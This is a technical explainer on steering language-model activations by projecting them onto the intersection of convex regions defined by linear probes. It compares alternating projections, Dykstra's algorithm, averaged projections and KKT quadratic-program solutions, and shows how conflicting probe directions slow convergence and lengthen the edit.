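# Steering a model toward several behavioral constraints at once using convex projections

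## Steering a model by keeping its activations inside regions

Activation steering techniques edit a language model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. They don't change its weights, the numbers learned in training. An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes for one token (a word or a piece of one) at a given layer. Each layer works on the activations from the layer before it, so an edit at one layer affects everything the model computes afterwards. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, worked with four open models of seven to eight billion weights, whose activations have 3,584 or 4,096 numbers each. Each activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

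The usual way to steer a model is to add a fixed vector to its activation. An alternative is to define a region of activation space for each wanted behavior, leave the activation alone if it is already in the region, and otherwise move it to the nearest point in the region. When several behaviors matter at once, the target is the overlap of their regions. The mathematics of this move has long been well understood for convex regions, but it is much less settled whether behaviors in language models occupy such regions.

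### Steering vectors

To make a steering vector for truthfulness, say, a researcher collects texts that show the behavior and texts that do not, runs the model on both sets, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(activations with the behavior) − mean(activations without it)

As the model then generates text, the researcher's code replaces each activation x at that layer with

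x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. A larger α pushes the model harder toward the behavior, and a negative α pushes it away. The details vary between studies. Raj used up to 900 matched pairs per behavior, each consisting of the same prompt with two opposed answers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a vector of length one at every token position at layer 40, halfway through the network.

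Subtracting averages makes sense if models store concepts as directions. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), like most work on steering vectors, starts from it. Early evidence came from vectors for single words. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) recall that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". They also give two reasons for caution. First, a model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and pushing an activation along one of them also moves it along others. Second, a difference of means can miss other differences between two groups of activations, which may have nearly the same average but differ in how widely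 they spread.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several earlier works in which applying one fixed steering strength α to varied inputs often gave poor results. For each of 56 combinations of model, behavior and steering direction, Raj picked the most effective strength that kept losses on three general benchmarks within one percentage point, with an allowance for statistical error. In 32 of the 56 cases, that strength was zero. Edits can reduce general performance, which is a reason to keep them small.

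### From a probe to a region

A probe is a small classifier, trained on labeled activations, that predicts a property such as toxicity from an activation. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products to get a score, w·x. Probes and steering vectors can come from the same data. For example, *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether the model will call an outside tool, with a probability of 0.5 or more counted as a yes, and a mean-difference vector to steer the model toward or away from calling one.

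A probe with a threshold b divides the space in two. The activations with

w·x ≥ b

form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The weights set which way the boundary faces, and the threshold sets where it stands. A probe that outputs a probability fits the same picture, because squeezing scores into the range from 0 to 1 keeps their order, and so every cutoff in probability matches a cutoff in raw score.

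In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2026) turn a behavior into a region by letting the user ask for a toxicity score between a lower and an upper bound, which defines a slab between two parallel boundaries. When they compared their method with others, they set the upper bound at a probability of 0.005. The threshold plays a role similar to that of the strength α, but it fixes where the activation must end up, whereas α fixes how far it moves.

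To get several properties at once, one can accept only the activations on the right side of every boundary. The steering literature calls the region where several half-spaces overlap a polytope, though geometers often reserve that word for bounded shapes. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) builds on this idea with a method called Safety Polytope. The method learns all the flat faces together from examples labeled only "safe" or "unsafe", and it counts an output as safe only if the output satisfies the constraint set by every face.

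*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to define a curved boundary for each safety constraint. *DIAL* (2026) uses a flat boundary but recomputes it at every token from the user's instruction and the text so far.

### The nearest point that lies in every region

As a running example, take a model with three linear probes at one layer, for truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Each has its own threshold, so there are three half-spaces, C₁, C₂ and C₃. In general there are k regions, and the problem for an activation x is to find the point y that solves

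minimize ‖y − x‖ subject to y ∈ C₁, y ∈ C₂, …, y ∈ Cₖ

where ‖y − x‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The points that meet every constraint make up the feasible region. If x is already one of them, then y = x and the model runs on undisturbed.

Convexity is what makes the problem well behaved. A convex set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A ball is convex and so is a half-space, while a ring is not. The move from a point to the nearest point of a set is a projection. If the set is convex, closed (it includes its own boundary) and not empty, there is always exactly one nearest point. Closedness guarantees that there is at least one, since a sequence of points in the set cannot creep toward the minimum distance without the set also containing a point that attains it. For uniqueness, suppose two different points p and q both lay at the smallest distance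 d from x. By convexity their midpoint m would lie in the set as well, and

‖x − m‖² = d² − ¼‖p − q‖²

so m would be nearer than either of them, which is a contradiction. A ring shows what goes wrong without convexity: from its center, every point of the inner edge is equally near.

The feasible region is the overlap of all the constraint regions. If those regions are closed and convex, the overlap is too. It is convex because the segment between any two of its points lies in every region. Unless the feasible region is empty, it contains exactly one point nearest to a given activation. If it is empty, no activation satisfies every constraint, and the problem as stated has no solution.

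A made-up example shows how this differs from adding one vector per behavior. Suppose the three probe directions have length one, so that score minus threshold gives the distance to the boundary. An activation clears the truthfulness threshold by 2 units and the helpfulness threshold by 0.5, but falls 1 unit short on harmlessness. The truthfulness direction is perpendicular to the other two, while the helpfulness and harmlessness directions point largely against each other, with a cosine of −0.8 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). Moving the activation one unit along the harmlessness direction brings it up to the harmlessness threshold but lowers the helpfulness score by 0.8, leaving it 0.3 below its threshold. This is interference, where an edit for one behavior worsens another. Projection instead moves the activation about 1.12 units, to the nearest point that satisfies all three probes,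 and leaves the truthfulness score unchanged.

If we add the three probe directions as steering vectors, all at strength 2, the edit is 2.4 units long and harmlessness is still 0.6 short of its boundary, because the helpfulness vector cancels most of the harmlessness vector. The activation reaches the harmlessness boundary only at strength 5. The edit is then 5.9 units long, and most of it is along the truthfulness direction, even though the activation already satisfied the truthfulness constraint. An engineer could reach the nearest point that satisfies all three constraints by choosing separate strengths (0 for truthfulness, about 0.83 for helpfulness and 1.67 for harmlessness), but those strengths suit only this activation, and the next token has a different one. Projection computes the strengths separately for each activation, and often they are all zero.

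Cheng and Amo Alonso tested steering on prompts that the unsteered model already continued acceptably. A fixed steering vector, which pushes activations even when they already comply, made the text less natural, judging by how predictable it was to another language model. Their method, which makes no edit when the probe score is within bounds, kept the text about as natural as before.

The arithmetic in the example is exact for probe scores but predicts what a model writes much less well. Raj steered one behavior while measuring another, across seven behaviors, four models and seven depths. The cosine between two steering vectors weakly predicted whether the second behavior would rise or fall (a rank correlation of 0.29), and the size of the cosine was almost unrelated to the size of the effect (0.04).

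### What the approach takes for granted

The projection moves an activation to the nearest point inside all the regions. To conclude that the model's answer will therefore be truthful, helpful and harmless, we need four assumptions.

1. The regions are convex. Half-spaces are convex by construction, so with linear probes the real question is whether a flat boundary separates a behavior from its absence. Probe accuracy bears on this, and so do comparisons with boundaries of other shapes. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) reports that a cone tends to beat flat faces for categories of harm whose unsafe activations bunch around one direction. If the unsafe activations fill a cone, the safe ones lie outside it, and the outside of a cone is not convex. Safety Polytope has a complication of its own. Its flat faces lie in a learned feature space, which activations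 enter through a layer that sets negative numbers to zero, and the matching region of the original activation space may not be convex.

2. The learned regions are the right ones. Here the evidence is accuracy on examples that the probe did not train on, above all on unfamiliar kinds of text. Cheng and Amo Alonso's probes reached about 90% for toxicity and 80% for sentiment on held-out examples from the same sources. They also tried steering from English to Spanish on unfamiliar prompts. Two models coped well, but for the small Gemma 2 model the average probability that the output was Spanish fell from 0.91 to 0.29 when the prompts were computer code. Tran and colleagues make their theoretical guarantees conditional on this assumption.

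3. The regions overlap. For a few half-spaces this is cheap. As long as no probe direction is a combination of the others, some activation satisfies all of them, whatever the thresholds, and three probes in 4,096 dimensions will almost always pass that test. Many constraints, or limits on how far an activation may stray, make it harder. Computation can settle whether an overlap exists. Finding out whether it lies anywhere near the activations a model normally produces takes measurements on real text.

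4. An activation inside the regions yields the intended text. Only tests of generated text can bear this out. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove a sufficient condition for their guarantee to carry over from activations to text: at every point of the space, the probe must give the same score that the output would receive after all the remaining layers had run. They concede that this rarely holds. In their experiments the edited activations landed in the target range every time, by the probe's measure, yet even extreme targets did not remove all toxic or negative text.

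Choosing the "nearest" point also assumes that changes of the same size matter equally in every direction, because straight-line distance treats all directions alike. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that this assumption does not fit real activations, in which some directions are entangled with many features and others with few. They use "collateral damage" to mean interference, or unintended change along other features, and estimate it by weighting each direction according to how strongly it appears in ordinary activations. In a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, higher damage was closely associated with lower accuracy on six benchmarks (correlations stronger than −0.9).

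A weighted distance of this kind would also give a unique nearest point, provided every direction has some weight. Nguyen and colleagues also hold the activation's length fixed, which confines it to the surface of a sphere. That surface is not convex, so the nearest point may not be unique. Chen and colleagues measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in each coordinate, so several points can tie for nearest.

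## How to find an activation that meets several constraints

When the constraint regions overlap, the task is to find the activation nearest to the model's own that meets every constraint. For a single linear probe, this takes one line of algebra. With several probes, an edit for one also changes the scores of the others, so the separate edits can't be added up. Alternating projections and averaged projections repeat the one-probe edit until they reach an activation that meets every constraint, but not necessarily the nearest. Dykstra's algorithm and quadratic programming find the nearest one.

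### One probe

Take a probe with weights w and threshold b, and an activation x whose score is too low, so that the shortfall b − w·x is positive. Any edit e that repairs this must raise the score by at least the shortfall:

w·e ≥ b − w·x

An edit of a given length raises the score most when it points along w, and the score then rises by ‖w‖‖e‖. So no successful edit can be shorter than (b − w·x)/‖w‖, and the only one that short points along w. The projection onto the half-space is therefore

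P(x) = x + (b − w·x) w/‖w‖² if w·x < b

P(x) = x otherwise

One factor of ‖w‖ in the denominator converts the shortfall from a score into a distance, and the other scales w to length one. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) derives the same formula for a model that takes both images and text as input, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator in case w is close to zero.

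The same method also works for a slab between a lower and an upper bound, like the one LiSeCo uses for toxicity. If the activation has crossed one of the bounds, it moves along w to that bound. *Projection Methods* (Bauschke and Koch, 2013) gives this projection for a road design problem in which safety rules keep a road's slope between two limits.

### Why the separate edits do not add up

A two-dimensional example shows how the methods differ. Probe A has weights (1, 0) and probe B has weights (0.6, 0.8). Both weight vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.6, and both thresholds are 1. The activation starts at (0, 0), where both scores are 0.

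The edit for A alone leads to (1, 0), and the edit for B alone leads to (0.6, 0.8). Adding both edits gives (1.6, 0.8), where both scores are 1.6. This overshoots because each edit also raises the other score by 0.6. The nearest feasible activation is (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 units from the start, compared with 1.79 for the sum of the edits.

If the cosine were −0.6, the sum would fall short instead, with both scores at 0.4. The sum is exactly right if the two directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, a method has to account for the overlap between the probes.

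### Alternating projections

The simplest repair is to apply the edits one after the other, and to compute each from wherever the last one ended:

1. Project the activation onto A's half-space.
2. Project the result onto B's half-space.
3. If a constraint still fails, return to step 1.

With more probes, each round visits every half-space once. In the example, step 1 gives (1, 0). B's score there is 0.6, so step 2 adds 0.4 times B's direction and reaches (1.24, 0.32). Both constraints now hold, so the method stops. If B goes first, the activation moves to (0.6, 0.8) and then stops at (1, 0.8). Both end points are feasible, and both lie 1.28 units from the start, about 15% farther than necessary.

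John von Neumann proved, in lecture notes first circulated in 1933, that repeatedly projecting a point onto two subspaces in turn converges to the point in their intersection nearest to the start. Subspaces are flat sets through the origin, such as lines and planes. Halperin later extended the theorem to any finite number of subspaces. Pinto (2023) notes in *On the finitary content of Dykstra's cyclic projections algorithm* that it also holds for affine sets, which are subspaces shifted away from the origin, provided they intersect.

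For closed convex sets in general, including half-spaces, the guarantee is weaker. Bregman proved in 1965 that alternating projections converge to a point in the intersection, if there is one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this is the nearest point, and in the example it isn't. Noferini and Poloni say in *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) that the limit is usually not the nearest point for non-affine sets. They cite Bauschke and Borwein (1996) for the convex case.

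Bregman's theorem has a second limitation, which does not affect language models. It guarantees only weak convergence, meaning that every fixed linear score of the successive points converges. In infinitely many dimensions, the points themselves can still fail to approach the limit. Hundal constructed such a case in 2004. *A family of alternating projection examples whose Cesàro means fail to converge* (2026) describes how the points in that case converge weakly to the origin while their lengths tend to a positive number. *The Method of Alternating Projections* (2018) points out that weak and ordinary convergence are the same in a space with finitely many dimensions. An activation with 4,096 numbers lies in such a space, so the points themselves converge.

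#### When the order matters

Projecting onto each set in turn leads to the nearest point in the intersection when the sets are affine, but can miss it when they are half-spaces. Suppose the engineer required scores of exactly 1, so that each region was a line instead of a half-space. At (1.24, 0.32), A's score is 0.24 too high, so the next projection would move the activation back to (1, 0.32), and the one after that would move it to (1.0864, 0.4352). The points converge to (1, 0.5), where the two lines cross. In any number of dimensions, each projection onto an affine set moves the activation at right angles to that set, and so at right angles to the intersection, which lies inside it. Because the activation never moves along the intersection, it converges to the point there nearest its start, whatever the order of the projections.

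Projecting onto a half-space doesn't change an activation that already satisfies the constraint, even one that clears the threshold by 0.24, so any excess from earlier edits stays in the result. The effect is clearer with B's threshold lowered to 0.5. If A goes first, the activation moves to (1, 0), where B's score is already 0.6, and stops there, at the nearest feasible point. If B goes first, the activation moves to (0.3, 0.4) and then to (1, 0.4), which keeps the 0.4 from an edit for B that turned out to be unnecessary.

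For two half-spaces, Ouyang (2020), in *Projecting onto intersections of halfspaces and hyperplanes*, worked out every case:

- If the two probe directions are perpendicular or parallel, a single round gives the nearest feasible point, whichever half-space comes first.
- If their cosine is positive, a single round always gives a feasible point. It fails to be the nearest one exactly when both constraints fail at the start and repairing the first does not also repair the second.
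- If their cosine is negative, repeated rounds converge to the nearest feasible point.

Alternating projections converge to the nearest point when the probes conflict, but can miss it when they agree. With a negative cosine, each edit lowers the other score, so no constraint ends up with an excess that would need removing. In Section 1's running example, the cosine between helpfulness and harmlessness was −0.8. Alternating projections there start with one unit along harmlessness, then add 0.3 along helpfulness, 0.24 along harmlessness, and so on in shrinking steps. The totals approach 1.67 for harmlessness and 0.83 for helpfulness, which are the strengths that give the nearest point, but the process takes many rounds and never quite finishes.

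### Dykstra's algorithm

To reach the nearest point in every case, a method must be able to take back part of an earlier edit. The algorithm that Dykstra published in 1983 does this by keeping a record of the current edit for each region. The records e₁, …, eₖ start at zero. A visit to region i then has three steps, given here in the form that Birgin and Raydan (2006), in *Dykstra's algorithm and robust stopping criteria*, use:

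1. Undo the region's last edit: z = x − eᵢ
2. Project onto the region: x = Pᵢ(z)
3. Record the new edit: eᵢ = x − z

At every stage the activation equals its starting point plus all the recorded edits. Alternating projections skip step 1.

For a half-space, each recorded edit is a multiple of the probe's weights, eᵢ = λᵢwᵢ, with λᵢ zero or positive. As *A Projection Method for Metric-Constrained Optimization* (2018) observes, a program then need not store a whole vector for each constraint. One number will do, and the three steps collapse into one update:

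new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ + (bᵢ − wᵢ·x)/‖wᵢ‖²)

When λᵢ, the steering strength for probe i, changes, the activation moves along wᵢ by the same amount. Alternating projections can only raise a strength. Dykstra's algorithm can also lower it, though not below zero, because a constraint of the form "at least b" never requires pushing a score down. The first three rounds of the example are as follows.

| Visit | Strength for A | Strength for B | Activation |
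|---|---|---|---|
| A, round 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B, round 1 | 1 | 0.4 | (1.24, 0.32) |
| A, round 2 | 0.76 | 0.4 | (1, 0.32) |
| B, round 2 | 0.76 | 0.544 | (1.0864, 0.4352) |
| A, round 3 | 0.6736 | 0.544 | (1, 0.4352) |
| B, round 3 | 0.6736 | 0.5958 | (1.0311, 0.4767) |
| Limit | 0.625 | 0.625 | (1, 0.5) |

Round 1 is identical to alternating projections. In round 2, A's score is 0.24 too high, so the algorithm reduces the strength for A from 1 to 0.76. This puts B's score below its threshold again, so the algorithm raises the strength for B. If B's threshold is lowered to 0.5 and B goes first, the algorithm cuts the strength for B back to zero and ends exactly at (1, 0) after three rounds.

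Dykstra proved that his algorithm converges for closed convex cones in a finite-dimensional space. In 1986, Boyle and Dykstra proved convergence for any finite number of closed convex sets with a common point, and showed that the limit is the point in the intersection nearest to the starting point.

A short argument shows why the limit must be the nearest point, at least when the recorded edits settle down too, as Noferini and Poloni explain. Call the start x₀ and the limit x\*. Each final edit eᵢ comes from a projection that ends at x\*, so it meets the boundary of region i at right angles and points into the region. For any other feasible point y, moving from x\* to y therefore never goes against eᵢ, which in symbols is eᵢ·(y − x\*) ≥ 0. The total edit x\* − x₀ is the sum of the eᵢ, so it satisfies the same inequality. Then

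‖y − x₀‖² = ‖x\* − x₀‖² + 2(x\* − x₀)·(y − x\*) + ‖y − x\*‖² ≥ ‖x\* − x₀‖²

and y is no nearer than x\*.

The corrections in Dykstra's algorithm can matter only when at least two probe directions have a positive cosine. Otherwise, an edit for one probe never leaves another with an unneeded surplus, so the algorithm never lowers a strength and makes the same moves as alternating projections, for any number of probes. The three probes in the running example meet this condition because their pairwise cosines are 0, 0 and −0.8.

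For half-spaces, Dykstra's algorithm needs only one more number per probe and a comparison with zero than plain alternating projections. Ouyang studies the plain method partly because the practical use of Dykstra's algorithm is "very complicated", which seems too strong for this case. Knowing when to stop is a more serious difficulty. Birgin and Raydan give a two-dimensional example with a half-space, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10, and a box, 3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4. Starting from (−49, 50), the algorithm ends each of its first 32 rounds at (3, 4). A program that stops when the point no longer changes would stop there, although (3, 4) lies outside the half-space and the right answer is (6, 4). The recorded edits keep changing during those rounds, so Birgin and Raydan propose stopping when the sum of the squared changes in the edits over one round is small enough.

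### Averaged projections

Both methods so far visit the regions one at a time. Averaged projections instead compute every projection from the same activation and move to the average of the results:

new x = (P₁(x) + P₂(x) + … + Pₖ(x))/k

No region goes first, so the result can't depend on their order. In the example, the projections of (0, 0) are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their average is (0.8, 0.4). The next rounds give (0.96, 0.48) and (0.992, 0.496), approaching (1, 0.5). Both scores stay slightly below 1 in every round, so a program that stops early leaves both constraints unmet.

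The method reaches the nearest point in this example because the example is symmetric: both scores start equally far below their thresholds. If B's threshold were 0.5, the first average would be (0.65, 0.2). B's constraint already holds there, so only A's constraint requires further edits, and the activation moves along A's direction toward (1, 0.2). The nearest feasible point is (1, 0). The method misses it because the first round applies half of the edit for B, and averaged projections cannot remove it later.

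In general, then, averaged projections converge to some feasible point, as alternating projections do. *Weak, Strong and Linear Convergence of a Double-Layer Fixed Point Algorithm* (2017) credits Auslender with treating general closed convex sets in finitely many dimensions. The result also follows from Bregman's theorem, by a device that Bauschke and Koch describe. Make k copies of the activation and treat them as a single point in a space with k times as many dimensions. In that space, define two convex sets:

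- the points whose first copy lies in region 1, whose second copy lies in region 2, and so on;
- the points whose copies are all equal.

Projecting onto the first set projects each copy onto its own region, and projecting onto the second replaces every copy with the average of the copies. Alternating between these projections is therefore the same as averaging projections in the original space. A point in both sets consists of identical copies of one activation that lies in every region.

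The same device yields a parallel version of Dykstra's algorithm. Only the k individual regions need recorded edits, because the points whose copies are all equal form a subspace, and a subspace needs none. This version does converge to the nearest feasible point. Birgin and Raydan trace it to Gaffke and Mathar and credit Iusem and De Pierro with a convergence proof.

### Solving for the strengths directly

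When every region is a half-space, the search for the nearest point is a quadratic program, meaning a problem that asks for the minimum of a quadratic function under linear constraints. Here the unknown is the edit e:

minimize ½‖e‖² subject to wᵢ·(x + e) ≥ bᵢ for i = 1, …, k

The factor ½ only tidies the algebra. To solve the program, give each constraint a multiplier λᵢ and form the Lagrangian, which combines the objective and the constraints in one expression:

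L = ½‖e‖² − Σ λᵢ(wᵢ·(x + e) − bᵢ)

Setting its derivative with respect to e to zero gives the first of four conditions, which carry the names of Karush, Kuhn and Tucker (KKT):

1. The edit is a combination of the probe weights: e = Σ λᵢwᵢ
2. Every constraint holds: wᵢ·(x + e) ≥ bᵢ
3. No multiplier is negative: λᵢ ≥ 0
4. A multiplier is zero unless the activation ends exactly on that constraint's boundary: λᵢ(wᵢ·(x + e) − bᵢ) = 0

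An edit that meets all four conditions is the shortest possible, by the same argument used to identify the limit of Dykstra's algorithm. The multipliers are again the steering strengths.

Condition 1 reduces the number of unknowns from d, perhaps 4,096, to k, one strength per probe. It requires the edit to lie in the span of the k probe directions, which means that the edit is a sum of multiples of them. The same result follows from geometry, because any part of the edit at right angles to every probe direction would add length without changing any score, so the shortest edit has no such part.

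To write the smaller problem down, let sᵢ = bᵢ − wᵢ·x be the shortfall of probe i, which is negative if the activation already clears the threshold. Let G be the Gram matrix, the k-by-k table whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢ·wⱼ. The strengths λ = (λ₁, …, λₖ) then solve

minimize ½λᵀGλ − sᵀλ subject to λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

With three probes, this problem has three unknowns, whatever the width of the model. Tibshirani (2017), in *Dykstra's Algorithm, ADMM, and Coordinate Descent*, shows that each time Dykstra's algorithm visits a region, it sets one unknown to its best value while keeping the others fixed, a technique called coordinate descent. Hildreth published the half-space version in 1957, before Dykstra's paper, as a method for quadratic programs.

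If there are only a few probes, no iteration is necessary. Condition 4 means that each constraint is either active, with the activation ending on its boundary, or irrelevant to the edit. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends simply testing the possible sets of active constraints when the problem is small. For each set, treat the active constraints as equations, solve for their strengths, and keep the answer if no strength is negative and every constraint holds. In the example there are four sets to test:

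- With no active constraint, the activation stays at (0, 0) and both constraints fail.
- With only A active, it moves to (1, 0) and B fails.
- With only B active, it moves to (0.6, 0.8) and A fails.
- With both active, the equations are λ_A + 0.6λ_B = 1 and 0.6λ_A + λ_B = 1. Both strengths come to 0.625, the activation moves to (1, 0.5), and all the conditions hold.

The test for negative strengths handles cases such as the lowered threshold for B. Treating both constraints as active moves the activation to (1, −0.125), with a strength of about −0.16 for B. This point satisfies both constraints, but the negative strength means that the edit unnecessarily lowers B's score to its threshold. Dropping B from the active set gives (1, 0), which is closer to the original activation.

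For two probes with weights of length one and cosine c, the case with both constraints active has a simple solution, equivalent to one that Ouyang states for half-spaces in general:

λ_A = (s_A − c·s_B)/(1 − c²)

λ_B = (s_B − c·s_A)/(1 − c²)

The two-probe formula applies when both resulting strengths are positive. If they aren't, at most one probe needs an edit, and the one-probe formula gives that edit. In the running example, with shortfalls of 1 for harmlessness and −0.5 for helpfulness, the two-probe formula gives the strengths stated earlier: 0.6/0.36 = 1.67 and 0.3/0.36 = 0.83. Tran and colleagues merge their constraints until at most two remain, then use a closed form for two constraints inside a language model.

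The equations for a set of active constraints have a single solution exactly when the probe directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. If two probes are duplicates, many pairs of strengths solve the equations, but they all produce the same edit, so a program can use any of them.

### The cost per token

The model repeats this for every token, so the amount of arithmetic matters. With k probes and d dimensions, computing the scores takes k × d multiplications, and adding the finished edit to the activation takes another k × d. For three probes and 4,096 dimensions, that is 24,576 multiplications. A model with seven billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so the scores and the edit increase the arithmetic by about one part in 285,000.

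With half-spaces, none of the methods needs to use the full activation again between computing the scores and applying the edit. The Gram matrix is enough to calculate how an edit along one probe direction changes every score. A round of alternating projections, averaged projections or Dykstra's algorithm therefore takes about k² multiplications, or nine for three probes. A program can compute the Gram matrix once, before the model runs, if the probes never change, but it must recompute the matrix at every token if the boundaries move each time, as they do in DIAL. With three probes, this takes another 24,576 multiplications, which is still very few.

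With a few linear probes, finding the nearest feasible point takes little computation, so saving computation is a poor reason to settle for another feasible point. For three probes, testing every active set takes eight small calculations and gives the exact answer. The number of sets doubles with each additional probe and passes one million at 20. Solvers for larger quadratic programs avoid testing every set by adding and removing active constraints one at a time. Dykstra's algorithm is another option at that size if an approximate answer is enough.

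Evidence for much larger systems comes from outside language models. *On the Effectiveness of Projection Methods for Convex Feasibility Problems*, by Censor, Chen and colleagues, reports experiments with up to tens of thousands of unknowns and hundreds of thousands of linear inequalities, in which projection methods often needed less computation than the alternatives. The task was to find any feasible point, which is easier than finding the nearest one. Bauschke and Koch add that projection methods are easy to program and need little memory, but don't always perform as well as specialized solvers.

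The reduction to k unknowns relies on flat boundaries with fixed directions. If one constraint has a curved boundary, such as a ball around the activation's usual position, the problem is no longer a quadratic program with linear constraints. Dykstra's algorithm still works because it only needs a way to project onto each region separately. Projecting onto a ball means moving an activation that lies outside it straight toward the center until it reaches the surface. If a learned region has no such formula, each projection is a separate optimization problem, so the number of rounds starts to matter.

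Counting multiplications can also mislead, because graphics processors handle large batches of independent work much better than long chains of small dependent steps. A processor can compute averaged projections for all regions at once, or test all active sets at once, which gives these methods an advantage over those that visit one region at a time. Timings are therefore more informative than counts. Nguyen and colleagues measured tokens per second for three other steering methods and for their own edit, which also has a closed form derived from KKT conditions, and found that steering slowed generation very little. However, their edit targets one direction, so the timings do not cover the extra work of reconciling several constraints.

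## How conflict between constraints slows convergence and enlarges the edit

When two probe directions point partly against each other, an edit for one probe undoes some of the edit for the other. Alternating projections then need more rounds, and the nearest activation that satisfies both probes lies farther away. An engineer with two or three probes can avoid the slow convergence by solving the quadratic program directly, but every exact method still has to make the longer edit because the constraints require it.

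### Two probes in conflict

We can reuse the two-dimensional example from the last section, with both thresholds at 1 and the activation at (0, 0), but flip the sign of probe B's first weight. Probe A then has weights (1, 0), probe B has weights (−0.6, 0.8), and the cosine c between them is −0.6. Adding the two single-probe edits gives (0.4, 0.8), which leaves both scores at 0.4. Alternating projections go as follows.

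| Visit | Activation | Shortfall of the other probe |
|---|---|---|
| A, round 1 | (1, 0) | 1.6 |
| B, round 1 | (0.04, 1.28) | 0.96 |
| A, round 2 | (1, 1.28) | 0.576 |
| B, round 2 | (0.6544, 1.7408) | 0.3456 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | 0 |

The first shortfall is 1.6 because the edit for A lowered B's score from 0 to −0.6. After that, every repair causes a new shortfall 0.6 times as large as the one it fixed. Raising one score by s takes an edit of length s, which lowers the other score by 0.6s. Since the other score was exactly at its threshold, it now falls short by 0.6s. Each round contains two such steps, so the shortfall is multiplied by c² = 0.36 per round.

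### The size of the smallest edit

The two-probe formula from the last section gives the size of the edit for any cosine. With both shortfalls equal to 1, each strength is 1/(1 + c), so the edit is (w_A + w_B)/(1 + c). The squared length of w_A + w_B is 2 + 2c, and therefore

‖e‖² = (2 + 2c)/(1 + c)² = 2/(1 + c)

For c = −0.6 this is 5, which matches the squared distance from (0, 0) to (1, 2). For four cosines, the table below gives the edit size, the number of rounds alternating projections need to cut the shortfall a hundredfold, and A's score after one round.

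| Cosine c | Smallest edit | Rounds for a hundredfold cut | A's score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.6 | 2.24 | about 5 | 0.04 |
| −0.9 | 4.47 | about 22 | −0.71 |
| −0.99 | 14.1 | about 230 | −0.97 |

Near c = −1, the number of rounds grows roughly with the square of the edit size. Unrelated probes are far from this extreme, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude around 1/64, which changes the edit by less than 1%. A cosine of −0.9 would suggest that the two behaviors trade off against each other in the data used to train the probes.

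At c = −0.99, both strengths are 100. The two pushes nearly cancel, leaving an edit of 14.1 units along a direction whose cosine with either probe is only 0.07. The edit thus depends on a component that accounts for 0.5% of each probe's squared weights. If that component is mostly noise from training, the edit moves the activation a long way but improves only the probe scores.

Agreement between the probes has the opposite effect on the edit, which shrinks from 1.41 toward 1 as c rises from 0 to 1. With unequal shortfalls, as long as both strengths come out positive, the formula becomes

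‖e‖² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2c·s_A·s_B)/(1 − c²)

For harmlessness and helpfulness in Section 1's running example, this gives the 1.12 units found there, compared with 1 unit for harmlessness alone.

### The Friedrichs angle

The factor c² comes from an exact theorem about subspaces. When the probes conflict, every projection lands on a boundary, so the activation moves as it would between two lines that cross at (1, 2). These lines are subspaces if we measure positions from the crossing point.

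The theorem uses the Friedrichs angle between two subspaces. Its cosine is the largest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, after removing the directions they share. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two probe boundaries that are not parallel have 4,095 dimensions each and share 4,094. That leaves one direction in each, and the cosine between these two directions is the same as the cosine between the probe directions, apart from its sign. *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections* (Badea, Grivaux and Müller, 2010) states the general rule that replacing both subspaces with their perpendicular complements leaves the Friedrichs angle unchanged.

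If θ is the Friedrichs angle, then the largest possible error after n rounds, for a start at distance 1 from the intersection, is

(cos θ)²ⁿ⁻¹

Aronszajn proved that the error is never larger than this, and Kayalar and Weinert proved that some starting point attains it. The exponent is 2n − 1 instead of 2n because the worst starting points already lie in the first subspace, so the first projection doesn't move them. In the example, the starting point is 2.24 units from (1, 2), so the bound is 1.34 after one round and 0.48 after two. The actual errors are 1.2 and 0.432.

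Mathematicians call convergence linear when the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. *Characterizing arbitrarily slow convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2007) says that for subspaces, either convergence is linear from every starting point or it can be made as slow as one likes by choosing the starting point. The second case requires infinitely many dimensions, so it can't occur with activations. But Noferini and Poloni point out that the factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, and at 0.9999 per round the guarantee is of little practical use.

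#### Three or more probes

Checking probes in pairs can miss a severe conflict. Suppose three probe directions all have a cosine of −0.49 with one another, and all three shortfalls are 1. Satisfying any two of the probes takes an edit of 1.98 units. For all three, each strength is 1/(1 + 2c), and

‖e‖² = 3/(1 + 2c) = 150

so the edit is 12.2 units long. Alternating projections between two of these probes cut the shortfall a hundredfold in about four rounds. With all three, the error shrinks by only 4% per round, and the same cut takes about 115 rounds. At a cosine of −0.5 the three directions would add up to zero, and no activation could satisfy all three constraints.

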